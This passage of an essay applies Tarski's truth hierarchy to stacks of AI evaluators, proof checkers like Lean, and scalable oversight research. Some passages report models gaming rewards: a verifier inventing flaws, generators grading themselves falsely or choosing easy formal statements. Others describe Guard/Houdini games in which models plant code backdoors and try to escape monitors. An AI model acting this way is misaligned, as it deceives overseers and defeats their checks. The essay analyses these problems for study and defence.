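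None of the failures involved a diagonal sentence. A judge's rejection doesn't make a picture of a cat match its prompt, and a wrong sum stays wrong whatever score it gets. The phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" does mention its own correctness, but its truth depends on the arithmetic, and an evaluator that rejected it would have been right. The self-assigned grades in Africa and Ting's study are closer to diagonal sentences, because each grade was a claim about the output that also determined its reward. Even there, a grade's accuracy depended on the external score, so the model could always have given an accurate grade.

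The success of anchors is stronger evidence that the failures are not Tarskian. An outside label helps when there is a correct verdict for the evaluator to learn, but with a diagonal sentence, learning the correct verdict changes what the correct verdict is. Suppose developers keep training an evaluator A on the sentence "The current version of A scores this sentence below 0.5". The correct label would push a low score up and a high score down, so with fresh labels and small updates, the score would hover around 0.5 for as long as training continued.

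Researchers could test whether this difficulty is statistical or Tarskian by training two evaluators, A and B. Both would train on sentences that each describe the score A currently gives that same sentence, and on matching sentences about B's scores. The researchers would correct the labels after every update and let each evaluator look up the other's scores. If the difficulty were statistical, because such sentences are rare or confusing, A should have similar trouble with both kinds, and more labels should help with both. If it were Tarskian, A would learn to judge the sentences about B but keep failing on those about itself, and B would do the reverse. Changing the threshold in the sentences from 0.5 to 0.7 should also make A's scores for the sentences about itself hover around 0.7, which random errors would not do.

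As with V0, any definite verdict that A gives on its own diagonal sentence must be wrong. An experiment could test whether this matters in practice. Researchers would have to train a generator in the ordinary way, correct its evaluator with outside labels until more labels stopped helping, and then examine the remaining errors. A Tarskian limit would appear as a cluster of errors on outputs whose correctness depends on the evaluator's own verdict, but which a different evaluator could judge correctly. Coding agents that can run their own graders are the most likely to produce such outputs, and none of these studies tested such an agent.

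## What an external, layered evaluator would need

An evaluator that can run V0 is right about V0's diagonal sentence, and outside labels keep a trained judge from collapsing. To get the first of these benefits reliably, developers could arrange evaluators in levels, much as Tarski arranged languages. Three rules would do:

1. Every evaluator has a level: 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. An evaluator may judge an output only if the correct verdict doesn't depend on verdicts given at its own level or above.
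3. An evaluator that receives any other output gives no score and passes the output up a level.

V0, at level 0, judges "91 is not prime" but abstains on "V0 scores this sentence below 0.5". V1 checks the record and finds that V0 gave no score, so the sentence is false and V1 rejects it. "V0 does not accept this sentence" is true for the same reason, and V1 accepts it. When V0 worked alone, it missed this truth by abstaining.

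The second rule has to cover the verdicts of every evaluator at the same level, not just the evaluator's own. Suppose E and F are both at level 1 and may judge claims about each other. E judges sentence A, "F accepts B", and F judges sentence B, "E rejects A". One of them must be wrong, even though neither has judged a claim about itself. V0 had to misjudge one of a similar pair of sentences.

An output's level also depends on the standard used to judge it. "The evaluator will reject this output" can stay at level 0 if the standard is a word limit, but it has to move to a higher level if the standard includes truth. With a mixed output, such as the one about the pharmacy's closing time, V0 could judge the first half and V1 the second.

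Sorting outputs into levels is the hard part. You can't tell from the wording of "Most of the answers accepted yesterday were false" whether it refers back to itself, and no general method can tell whether a program's behaviour will depend on a verdict. A cautious sorter would send anything doubtful to a higher level, since a false alarm uses only a little extra computing time. But no evaluator in the stack can judge a claim about the whole stack's final verdict, so something else would have to handle it.

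### Truth one level at a time

Arithmetic contains a hierarchy like this. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but logicians can write one for all sentences up to a fixed complexity. *Varieties of truth definitions* (Gruza and Łełyk, 2023) describes the standard construction, which measures a sentence by its depth, or how many logical signs are nested inside one another. "1 + 1 = 2" has depth 0, "some x has x + x = 7" has depth 1, and the negation of that has depth 2.

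Tr₀ accepts an equation without variables if both sides have the same value. For n above 0, Trₙ accepts a sentence in any of these cases:

- It has depth below n, and Trₙ₋₁ accepts it.
- It has depth n and the form "not A", and Trₙ₋₁ doesn't accept A.
- It has depth n and the form "A and B", and Trₙ₋₁ accepts both parts.
- It has depth n and the form "some x has property A", and Trₙ₋₁ accepts the result of putting some particular number in place of x.

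For example, Tr₀ rejects "0 + 0 = 7", "1 + 1 = 7" and every later equation in the series. So Tr₁ rejects "some x has x + x = 7", and Tr₂ accepts its negation. These are definitions rather than programs, because the series never ends.

Each Trₙ has a diagonal sentence Dₙ, equivalent to "Trₙ does not accept Dₙ". Trₙ classifies every sentence of depth n or less correctly, but it cannot classify Dₙ correctly, so Dₙ must be deeper than n. Trₙ accepts nothing deeper than n, so Dₙ is true, and a later formula in the series accepts it.

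The series can't be merged into one formula. A single formula Tr(n, x) that worked for every n would define truth for all of arithmetic, since n could be set to the depth of x, and Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition. The n in Trₙ is therefore only a label, and each Trₙ is a separate formula. Each one after Tr₀ contains five copies of the one before, so Tr₁₀ written out in full contains nearly ten million copies of Tr₀.

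Logicians also classify sentences by their pattern of quantifiers, and Mercier and colleagues note that, for each n, arithmetic can define truth for the Σₙ sentences. The formula that defines truth for one such class needn't be more complex than the sentences in it, as in Levy's result about set theory. But it must be more complex than those sentences if the class includes the negation of each of its members. Outputs about verdicts normally form a class like this, because anyone who can write "V0 accepted answer 12" can also write "V0 did not accept answer 12".

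A new symbol can cover all depths at once. Gruza and Łełyk describe a theory that adds a predicate T to arithmetic, with one axiom for equations and one each for "not", "and" and "some". Every instance of the T-schema for the original language follows. A definition of truth can be "conservative", meaning that it proves no sentence of arithmetic that the basic axioms didn't already prove. New sentences of arithmetic do become provable if one also allows a modest form of induction for sentences containing T. A theory can therefore express truth for a lower language without adding information about that language's subject. Similarly, an evaluator at level 1 may be able to judge V0's verdicts and still be no better than V0 at chemistry.

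### What "richer" could mean for a network

Tarski's metalanguage has to be more expressive than the object language. A second network of the same design as the first is not more expressive, because both read English and each could compute any function the other can, given suitable weights. A higher evaluator needs something else, and there are at least four candidates.

The most direct requirement is the ability to run the lower evaluator or read its recorded verdicts. This alone is enough to judge the lower evaluator's diagonal sentences, and a short script that looks up the score can do it. When a recorded verdict exists, it is better than a fresh run, because language models usually answer with some randomness and the second verdict may differ from the first. If nobody has scored an output yet, the higher evaluator has to run the lower one to judge a claim about its score.

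Access to facts gives a judge a different kind of advantage. The judge might have the true answer, the results of running code, or a search engine. These external anchors prevented collapse in training. They help with ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than diagonal ones. But they have no counterpart in Tarski's hierarchy, where the metalanguage differs from the object language in vocabulary, not in evidence.

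Independent weights and labels are supposed to give the higher evaluator different blind spots. How much this matters depends on how much a single model can gain by checking again. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models check the same proof several times. Rejecting the proof if any check found a flaw helped a good deal, while taking a majority vote barely helped.

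Suppose each of nine checks has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. At least one will notice it 96 per cent of the time, but a majority will do so only 10 per cent of the time. However, rejecting a proof whenever any one check faults it produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly faults a correct proof 2 per cent of the time, this rule will reject about 17 per cent of correct proofs.

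Huang and colleagues' best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. On 1,000 competition-level solutions that people had graded, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92 per cent of the correct proofs and caught about two thirds of the flawed ones. The layered method accepted 85 per cent and caught 82 per cent. Both used the same weights, so a model can evidently find many errors that it misses on a first reading. But repetition won't help if the model has no chance of noticing a flaw, and catching that flaw requires a judge that differs in the relevant way.

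Human graders also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained a critical error, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. An evaluator's place in a hierarchy is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, and a person at the top may be less reliable on a given proof than the model below.

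The fourth candidate is a formal checker, which replaces learned judgment with a fixed procedure. Two systems for judging mathematical proofs, one learned and one formal, show what these additions achieve.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe three roles:

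| Role | Task | Where its training signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Write a proof and assess it | The verifier and meta-verification |
| Verifier | List a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 | Experts' scores for proofs, then the meta-verifier as well |
| Meta-verifier | Judge whether the verifier's criticisms are real and justify its score | Experts' scores for the verifier's analyses |

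The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on how close its score came to the expert's. If a proof deserved 0 because of a mistake in step 5, the verifier could invent a mistake in step 2, give the proof 0, and still earn full reward. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

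The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose scores were also part of the reward the verifier had just been trained on. Chen and Pan's outside panel also gave a generator much higher scores after the generator had trained on them, without a matching rise in quality. Experts' grades for the new analyses would have been better evidence that the verifier had stopped inventing flaws.

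The generator had a related weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made 76 per cent of its reward depend on the verifier's score for the proof and 24 per cent on the self-assessment. The second part was high only if the generator's score for itself matched the verifier's and its analysis passed meta-verification. With a perfect analysis, the rewards come out as follows:

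| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here, a model is rewarded for predicting another evaluator's verdict, so false confidence lowers its reward. In Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, a model increased its reward by giving itself full marks whatever it wrote.

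As proofs became harder to grade, the researchers had the verifier analyse each one many times. An analysis that reported a flaw counted as valid if most meta-verifications confirmed it. If enough valid analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, it received 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

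The levels are not separate models. In each round, the generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from weights that combined the abilities to generate and verify proofs. After the first stage, the verifier had also learned meta-verification. For the hardest problems, one final model wrote the proofs and checked them. The meta-verifier is thus no more expressive than the verifier, but its task is easier, since confirming an error in step 5 usually takes less work than finding it in a long proof.

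Experts graded the system's finished proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Since people graded the proofs, these scores clearly weren't just the result of the model's own judge becoming more lenient. The result shows that a model with separate internal roles can improve a lot after starting from expert labels, but it doesn't show how long the improvement would last without new ones.

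In the earlier *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Tianhao Wu and colleagues extended Yuan's self-rewarding method by having the same model also compare its own grades, then training it on its preferences between answers and between grades. This adds a layer in name only, because all the layers share one set of weights. No mathematician or other expert had graded the judgments that the top layer compared, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier at least began with outside evidence about what a good criticism looks like.

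### What a proof checker guarantees

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer normally checks every step of a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof-checking language that Moser and colleagues used, a small program called the kernel takes a formal statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the proof follows Lean's rules.

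Lean's kernel has to check whether a given text proves a given statement, but never whether a statement without a proof is true. An algorithm can check proofs without error, so neither Tarski's theorem nor undecidability prevents this. The method is incomplete, however, because some true statements have no proof in Lean and the kernel will never accept them.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses that the software preparing proofs for the kernel is untrusted by design, and that the kernel must reject bad proofs on its own. A correct kernel will therefore accept only valid proofs, even if the generator lacks knowledge, makes mistakes or was trained to deceive.

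Lean's acceptance of a proof shows that the statement is true only if Lean's rules are sound. Lean can't prove their soundness by itself, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Palalansoukî, 2024) reports a proof, checked in Lean, of a version of that theorem for theories of arithmetic.

The argument for soundness therefore starts outside Lean. *Lean4Lean* describes Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's rules are consistent if a certain set theory is. That theory is the usual one with added axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Later versions of Lean added features that the proof didn't cover. Carneiro's new checker, also called Lean4Lean, is written in Lean and has a partial proof of its own correctness. It can check its own source code, but passing that check is no better evidence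 of soundness than a reward model's high score for its own reliability.

A newer checker, con-leche, has a complete proof of consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, by this proof, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel checked the proof. However, the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, which Lean can't prove alone, so it gives no guarantee to anyone who doubts the set theory.

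### When checkers make the same mistake

A kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developer had already fixed in a newer version.

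Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared keeping a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes were found in a deliberate search, not in a proof anyone had relied on, so they aren't quite the case Paulson was looking for. But they suggest that a second checker reduces the risk if its mistakes differ from the kernel's.

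Checkers that share a design can fail in the same way. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the relevant part of its design. Similarly, three outside language models accepted the same formulaic solutions in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. A proof of correctness, such as con-leche's, rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Lean's developers therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

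Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI agents would look for kernel bugs instead of proving what they were asked to. He had not seen an agent do this without being told to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

### The statement and the intention

Even a perfect kernel would not show whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A user might write this in Lean using its natural numbers for a, b, c and n. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

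That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the statement too weak might go unnoticed. Suppose the user excluded 0 but accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so the equation fails, and the kernel would accept a two-line proof of a trivial statement that carries the name of a great theorem.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages.

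In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a complete proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and that the result has 43.1 million lines of code. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The work exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 more noteworthy problems, the most substantial in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The kernel checked individual steps more strictly than human readers had over decades.

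The kernel did not check whether the final statement is the classification theorem. Understanding that statement requires knowing how the code defines each family and each sporadic group, and Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system was able to prove it.

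This evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If a faulty definition left a simple group off the list, the statement would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist unless Lean were inconsistent. If a definition let in groups that don't belong, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof alone wouldn't reveal the error.

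More kernels can't close this gap, because they would all check proofs of the same formal statement. In Tarski's terms, the Lean statement belongs to the object language. Whether it means that every finite simple group is on the familiar list is a question in the metalanguage, because it concerns both that statement and what mathematicians mean in English. A mathematician could narrow the gap by proving known facts about the definitions in Lean, such as that the group labelled "Monster" has the right number of elements, about 8 × 10⁵³, but someone would still have to judge whether those facts were enough.

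Even so, 5,600 lines are far easier to read than 43.1 million. Because the kernel checks the enormous proof, the reader has to judge only whether a comparatively short text says what its author meant. Sometimes it clearly doesn't, as with some of the several hundred mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

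The same gap matters when a kernel's result is used as a reward. Suppose a user asks a question in English, and the generator writes both the formal statement and its proof. Training only on whether the kernel accepts the proof would favour statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they match the question. Developers can avoid this by having a person write the statement first. Otherwise they need another evaluator to compare the English question with the Lean statement. If that evaluator is a language model, the generator can learn to exploit its mistakes.

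## Whether the layers of evaluation can end

A language model that compares an English question with its Lean statement can make mistakes, so developers might want another evaluator to check it, and another to check that one. Any actual series of evaluators is finite, and nothing checks the last evaluator.

Verdicts at lower levels can be correct even if nothing checks the top level. If V0 accepts "91 is not prime", that verdict is correct whether or not V1 has checked it. But stopping at some level limits what developers can promise, because a claim such as "this stack never approves a false proof" is only as reliable as the last evaluator.

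Stopping is easier to defend if the work gets easier at each level. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether criticizing a criticism is easier than criticizing the original work. In its experiments with people, judging at a higher level was more effective than judging the work directly, for similar effort. If this held at every level, the series could end with a question that a person can answer in a minute. However, if a critic misses a flaw, the next level has no criticism of that flaw to check.

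### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no tower of supervisors can guarantee that a general AI system is safe. He calls a system "general" if it can carry out any computation and rewrite itself. His argument has four steps.

1. A system can evade a supervisor that looks at only a fixed set of inputs. It changes its behaviour on one input outside the set, and every check gives the same result as before.
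2. A supervisor without this blind spot must be at least as expressive as the system it audits, so it is a general system too.
3. No algorithm can decide, for every general system, whether its next change to itself will preserve its safety. The same goes for a supervisor's reliability.
4. Another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. Every certificate from a finite tower therefore depends on a top supervisor that nothing has certified.

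The conclusion is correct if a certificate has to be unconditional, but no proof meets that standard. Even con-leche's proof of consistency assumes a set theory. A certificate that depends on a modest assumption can still be valuable.

The first step assumes that a supervisor can learn about a program only by watching it run. Gumbau Mezquita infers that any check that finishes can cover only a limited part of the program's behaviour. But a supervisor can also read the code. Anyone who reads a one-line program that prints "no" whatever the input knows its output for infinitely many inputs.

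A supervisor also doesn't have to rewrite itself to audit a system that does. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor keeps changing, so it doesn't cover a frozen one. A learned judge can become unreliable when frozen, as Chen and Pan found when their generator moved away from the images that the judge could assess. A correct proof checker doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof stays valid.

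The third step comes from Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works for all programs but does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Developers need a proof only about the supervisor they build, and they can design it with that proof in mind.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example also shows a gap in this step. The property is that a program answers every input, and after each change the program can answer input 0 at most. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the change affects this property, but only because none can decide whether the program had it before. If we know that it did, we also know that the change destroys it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the next step of a system already known to be safe is always unpredictable.

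For some kinds of change, we can't predict whether a system's successor will be safe. Suppose a system's reply to input 0 is the code of its successor. The successor could then be any program, so we can't infer anything about it from the present system's safety. Predictability depends largely on which changes developers allow. For example, the agent that Moser and colleagues describe makes only changes that it can prove are improvements.

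A supervisor can also check a narrower claim than the one the system makes. Lean's kernel is far simpler than the agents whose proofs it checks, because it has to check only the proof it is given. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person who questions a more capable model. The person accepts an answer only if it passes certain checks, and never has to predict what else the model might do. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 10 per cent and a false answer has to pass three independent checks, the chance that it passes all three is at most one in a thousand.

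### Levels that nobody can assign in advance

A tower also needs a rule for who may judge whom, and Kripke argued that no fixed rule fits ordinary talk about truth. In his hypothetical example about the Watergate scandal, John Dean, formerly President Nixon's White House lawyer, asserts, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon asserts, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each man means to include the other's remark.

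In Tarski's hierarchy, a statement can concern the truth only of statements at lower levels. If Dean's and Nixon's remarks are at different levels, the lower one can't cover the higher one, and if they are at the same level, neither covers the other. So no assignment of levels lets each remark cover the other, as both men intended.

Yet the facts often settle both remarks. Suppose something else Dean said about Watergate was true. Then Nixon's remark is false, whether or not Dean's is true. Dean's remark is true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, and false otherwise. In some other cases, the facts don't settle the remarks. If neither man has said anything else about Watergate, each remark is true exactly when the other is false, and no fact determines which one is true.

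Even without such a circle, a speaker may not know which level to choose. Nixon may have commented on what Dean said about someone else's testimony, and so on down a long chain. Kripke concluded that a statement should "seek its own level", and that level depends on what other people have said.

Two AI reviewers, R and S, may report on each other's work. R writes, "Every report S files today contains a false claim", and S writes the same about R. If each reviewer has a fixed level, at least one of them can't make its intended claim. A third evaluator above both can often determine whether the claims are true by finding another report from R or S that is entirely true, but it has to read the day's reports first. Developers also can't know in advance how many levels they will need, since a report may be about a report about a report.

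A timestamped log offers a partial solution. If each claim may concern only earlier entries, circular references are impossible, and the order of the entries replaces the levels. "S rejected answer 12 at 10:05" is then an ordinary fact about the record. However, the restriction changes what people can say, since "every report S files today" would have to mean "every report S has filed so far today".

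The philosopher Haim Gaifman (1992) proposed a related method, which gives truth values to particular occurrences of a sentence. Suppose a page has the same words on two lines:

Line 1: The sentence on line 1 is not true.
Line 2: The sentence on line 1 is not true.

The occurrence on line 1 gets the value "gap" and the one on line 2 gets "true". An evaluator could do the same by attaching its verdicts to log entries instead of texts. If both lines were "V0 does not accept the sentence on line 1", V0 could abstain on line 1 and then correctly accept line 2 itself, without a second evaluator.

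This works only if V0's input identifies which line it is judging. A reward model that receives only the text, and always gives the same text the same score, must score both lines the same. The method also leaves a sentence that V0 can't judge correctly, "V0 never accepts any occurrence of this sentence". If V0 ever accepts it, the sentence is false, and if V0 never does, V0 fails to accept a true sentence.

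Some philosophers still prefer levels. In *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, Glanzberg (2018) argues that hierarchies are better motivated than their critics suppose and can give more workable theories. For an evaluator, the case for fixed levels is mostly practical, because developers can enforce them without first working out what everyone else has written. Fixed levels do prohibit some harmless outputs.

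### What each step up assumes

Logicians have studied series in which each theory adds an assurance about the one before. The first theory, T₀, consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic. If T₀ is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing explored what happens when one keeps adding such missing statements. T₁ is T₀ with the axiom "T₀ is consistent", T₂ is T₁ with the axiom "T₁ is consistent", and so on. T_ω follows all of these and has the axioms of every earlier theory. T_ω₊₁ then adds the axiom that T_ω is consistent.

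Turing proved that for any true sentence of the form "every number has property F", where a computer can check F for each number, some series of this kind proves the sentence by stage ω + 1.

The trouble, as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains, is that the truth of the sentence enters through the way one describes the axioms. In a simplified version of the trick, a program L lists the axioms of T₀ but adds "0 = 1" if it ever finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unproved in Turing's time.

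1. If Fermat's theorem is true, L lists exactly the axioms of T₀.
2. T₀ can prove that a counterexample would make L's list inconsistent.
3. So T₀ together with the axiom "L's list is consistent" proves Fermat's theorem.

The new axiom is a modest claim about T₀ only if L lists just the axioms of T₀. To know that it does, one must already know that L never finds a counterexample, which is Fermat's theorem. Turing recognised the problem and wrote that his result was "of no value" as a way of proving such theorems.

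Later work used stronger assurances, called reflection principles. Local reflection for a theory T consists of the axioms "If T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Uniform reflection consists of the axioms "For every number n, if T proves that n has property F, then n has property F" for every formula expressing a property F. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) attributes to Turing the conjecture that repeated local reflection could prove every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that repeated uniform reflection can prove them all.

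Pakhomov and colleagues showed that this takes at most ω + 1 steps for truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z". But different truths may need different descriptions of the series. If a single description worked for them all, a program could list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Tarski's theorem also limits how a theory can express these assurances. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, points out that stating "everything T proves is true" in a single sentence requires a definition of truth for the sentences it covers. Arithmetic can define truth only for sentences up to a fixed complexity. Feferman's version avoids the problem by using infinitely many axioms, one for each formula.

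Each step assumes that the theory below is trustworthy. If T₀ proves a falsehood, every later theory proves it too, because each contains all the axioms of the one before. A higher evaluator has an advantage over a higher theory, because V1 can overrule V0.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a framework in which anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its uniform reflection principle. On this view, moving up a level makes an existing commitment explicit. This reasoning doesn't apply to reward models, because developers use them knowing that they make mistakes. Using a reward model therefore doesn't commit developers to the claim that whatever it approves is true, and they need separate evidence for each level of evaluation.

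### People as the top level

Turing thought that people had to supply intuition at each step. He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgments, and ingenuity, which arranges propositions so that the intuitive steps are hard to doubt. No formal logic can remove the need for intuition. He therefore wanted a logic that shows clearly where a step relies on intuition and puts as little strain on it as possible. He also noted that intuitive judgments are often, but not always, right.

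This is a better reason to put people at the top of a stack of evaluators than any advantage in language. Human judges use the same English as the models, including its word "true", so they don't speak a richer language in Tarski's sense. Diagonal sentences exist for human judges too. If a reviewer called Maria has to approve every true statement and no others, she can't correctly handle "Maria will not approve this sentence".

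The layers of evaluation can end with people where acceptability depends on their approval, as it plausibly does for tact, because the lower evaluators are meant to predict people's considered response. On questions of fact, however, people's labels are only evidence from outside the generator.

People also know what they meant to ask. A proof checker meets Turing's demand well here, because people then only have to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions express what they meant.

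A person can also end the series of evaluations by taking responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents refer cases to a responsible person when the written rules don't settle them. A component trained on the record of that person's decisions may refuse a request, narrow it or require further approval at the speed of the agent. Only the person may approve a request, and the component's output is "not a source of authority".

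The arrangement is sensibly cautious, because a wrong refusal by the component wastes time but releases nothing harmful. However, wrong refusals may go unnoticed if the person never sees the refused requests, so someone should probably review a sample of the refused requests. Giving a person the final decision establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't make mistakes less likely, especially if the person knows less than the system whose request they are judging.

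### Weaker judges of stronger models

Tarski's metalanguage has to be richer than its object language, but AI developers often need a weaker judge to evaluate a stronger model. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. One proposal, recursive reward modelling, starts with models that learn to predict human preferences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how these models give feedback to other models, and how successively more capable reward models help to train more powerful systems. People may have the final authority in such a series even though they are its weakest judges.

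Another proposal has two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges were less accurate when a single model argued its case and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In trials with people, many of the errors occurred because the model obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent has a reason to point out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics.

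*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) explains that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's signal has converged. The paper's experiments, like the earlier ones it follows, used debaters without that training.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker overseer's chances depend on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it:

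- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after two models have argued.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, and a third model narrates the outcome.

They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91 per cent of the time. Each model had separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, and a rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. More capable models were better Guards in all four games, but in Debate and Wargames they were hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, ability helped Houdini more. More of the stronger models' flaws worked, though they were no harder to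 spot.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Their formula implies that adding steps helps only up to a point. For example, suppose that a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. If ability helps both roles equally, the chances are as follows:

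| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but more of them are needed, and each can fail. Four steps are best here. If Houdini is more likely to win the game when both players are equally able, a single step is best.

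Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points more capable, using the best number of steps, in each of the four games they had measured. The chance was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks. The chances fell further as the gap in capability grew.

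These percentages are rough. The experiments tested only single steps, the estimates for longer series assume that the fitted trends continue, and the models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If one Guard misses a flaw and the flawed system becomes the next Guard, the errors could compound. But developers who noticed a failure could go back a step and try again, which the calculation doesn't allow for.
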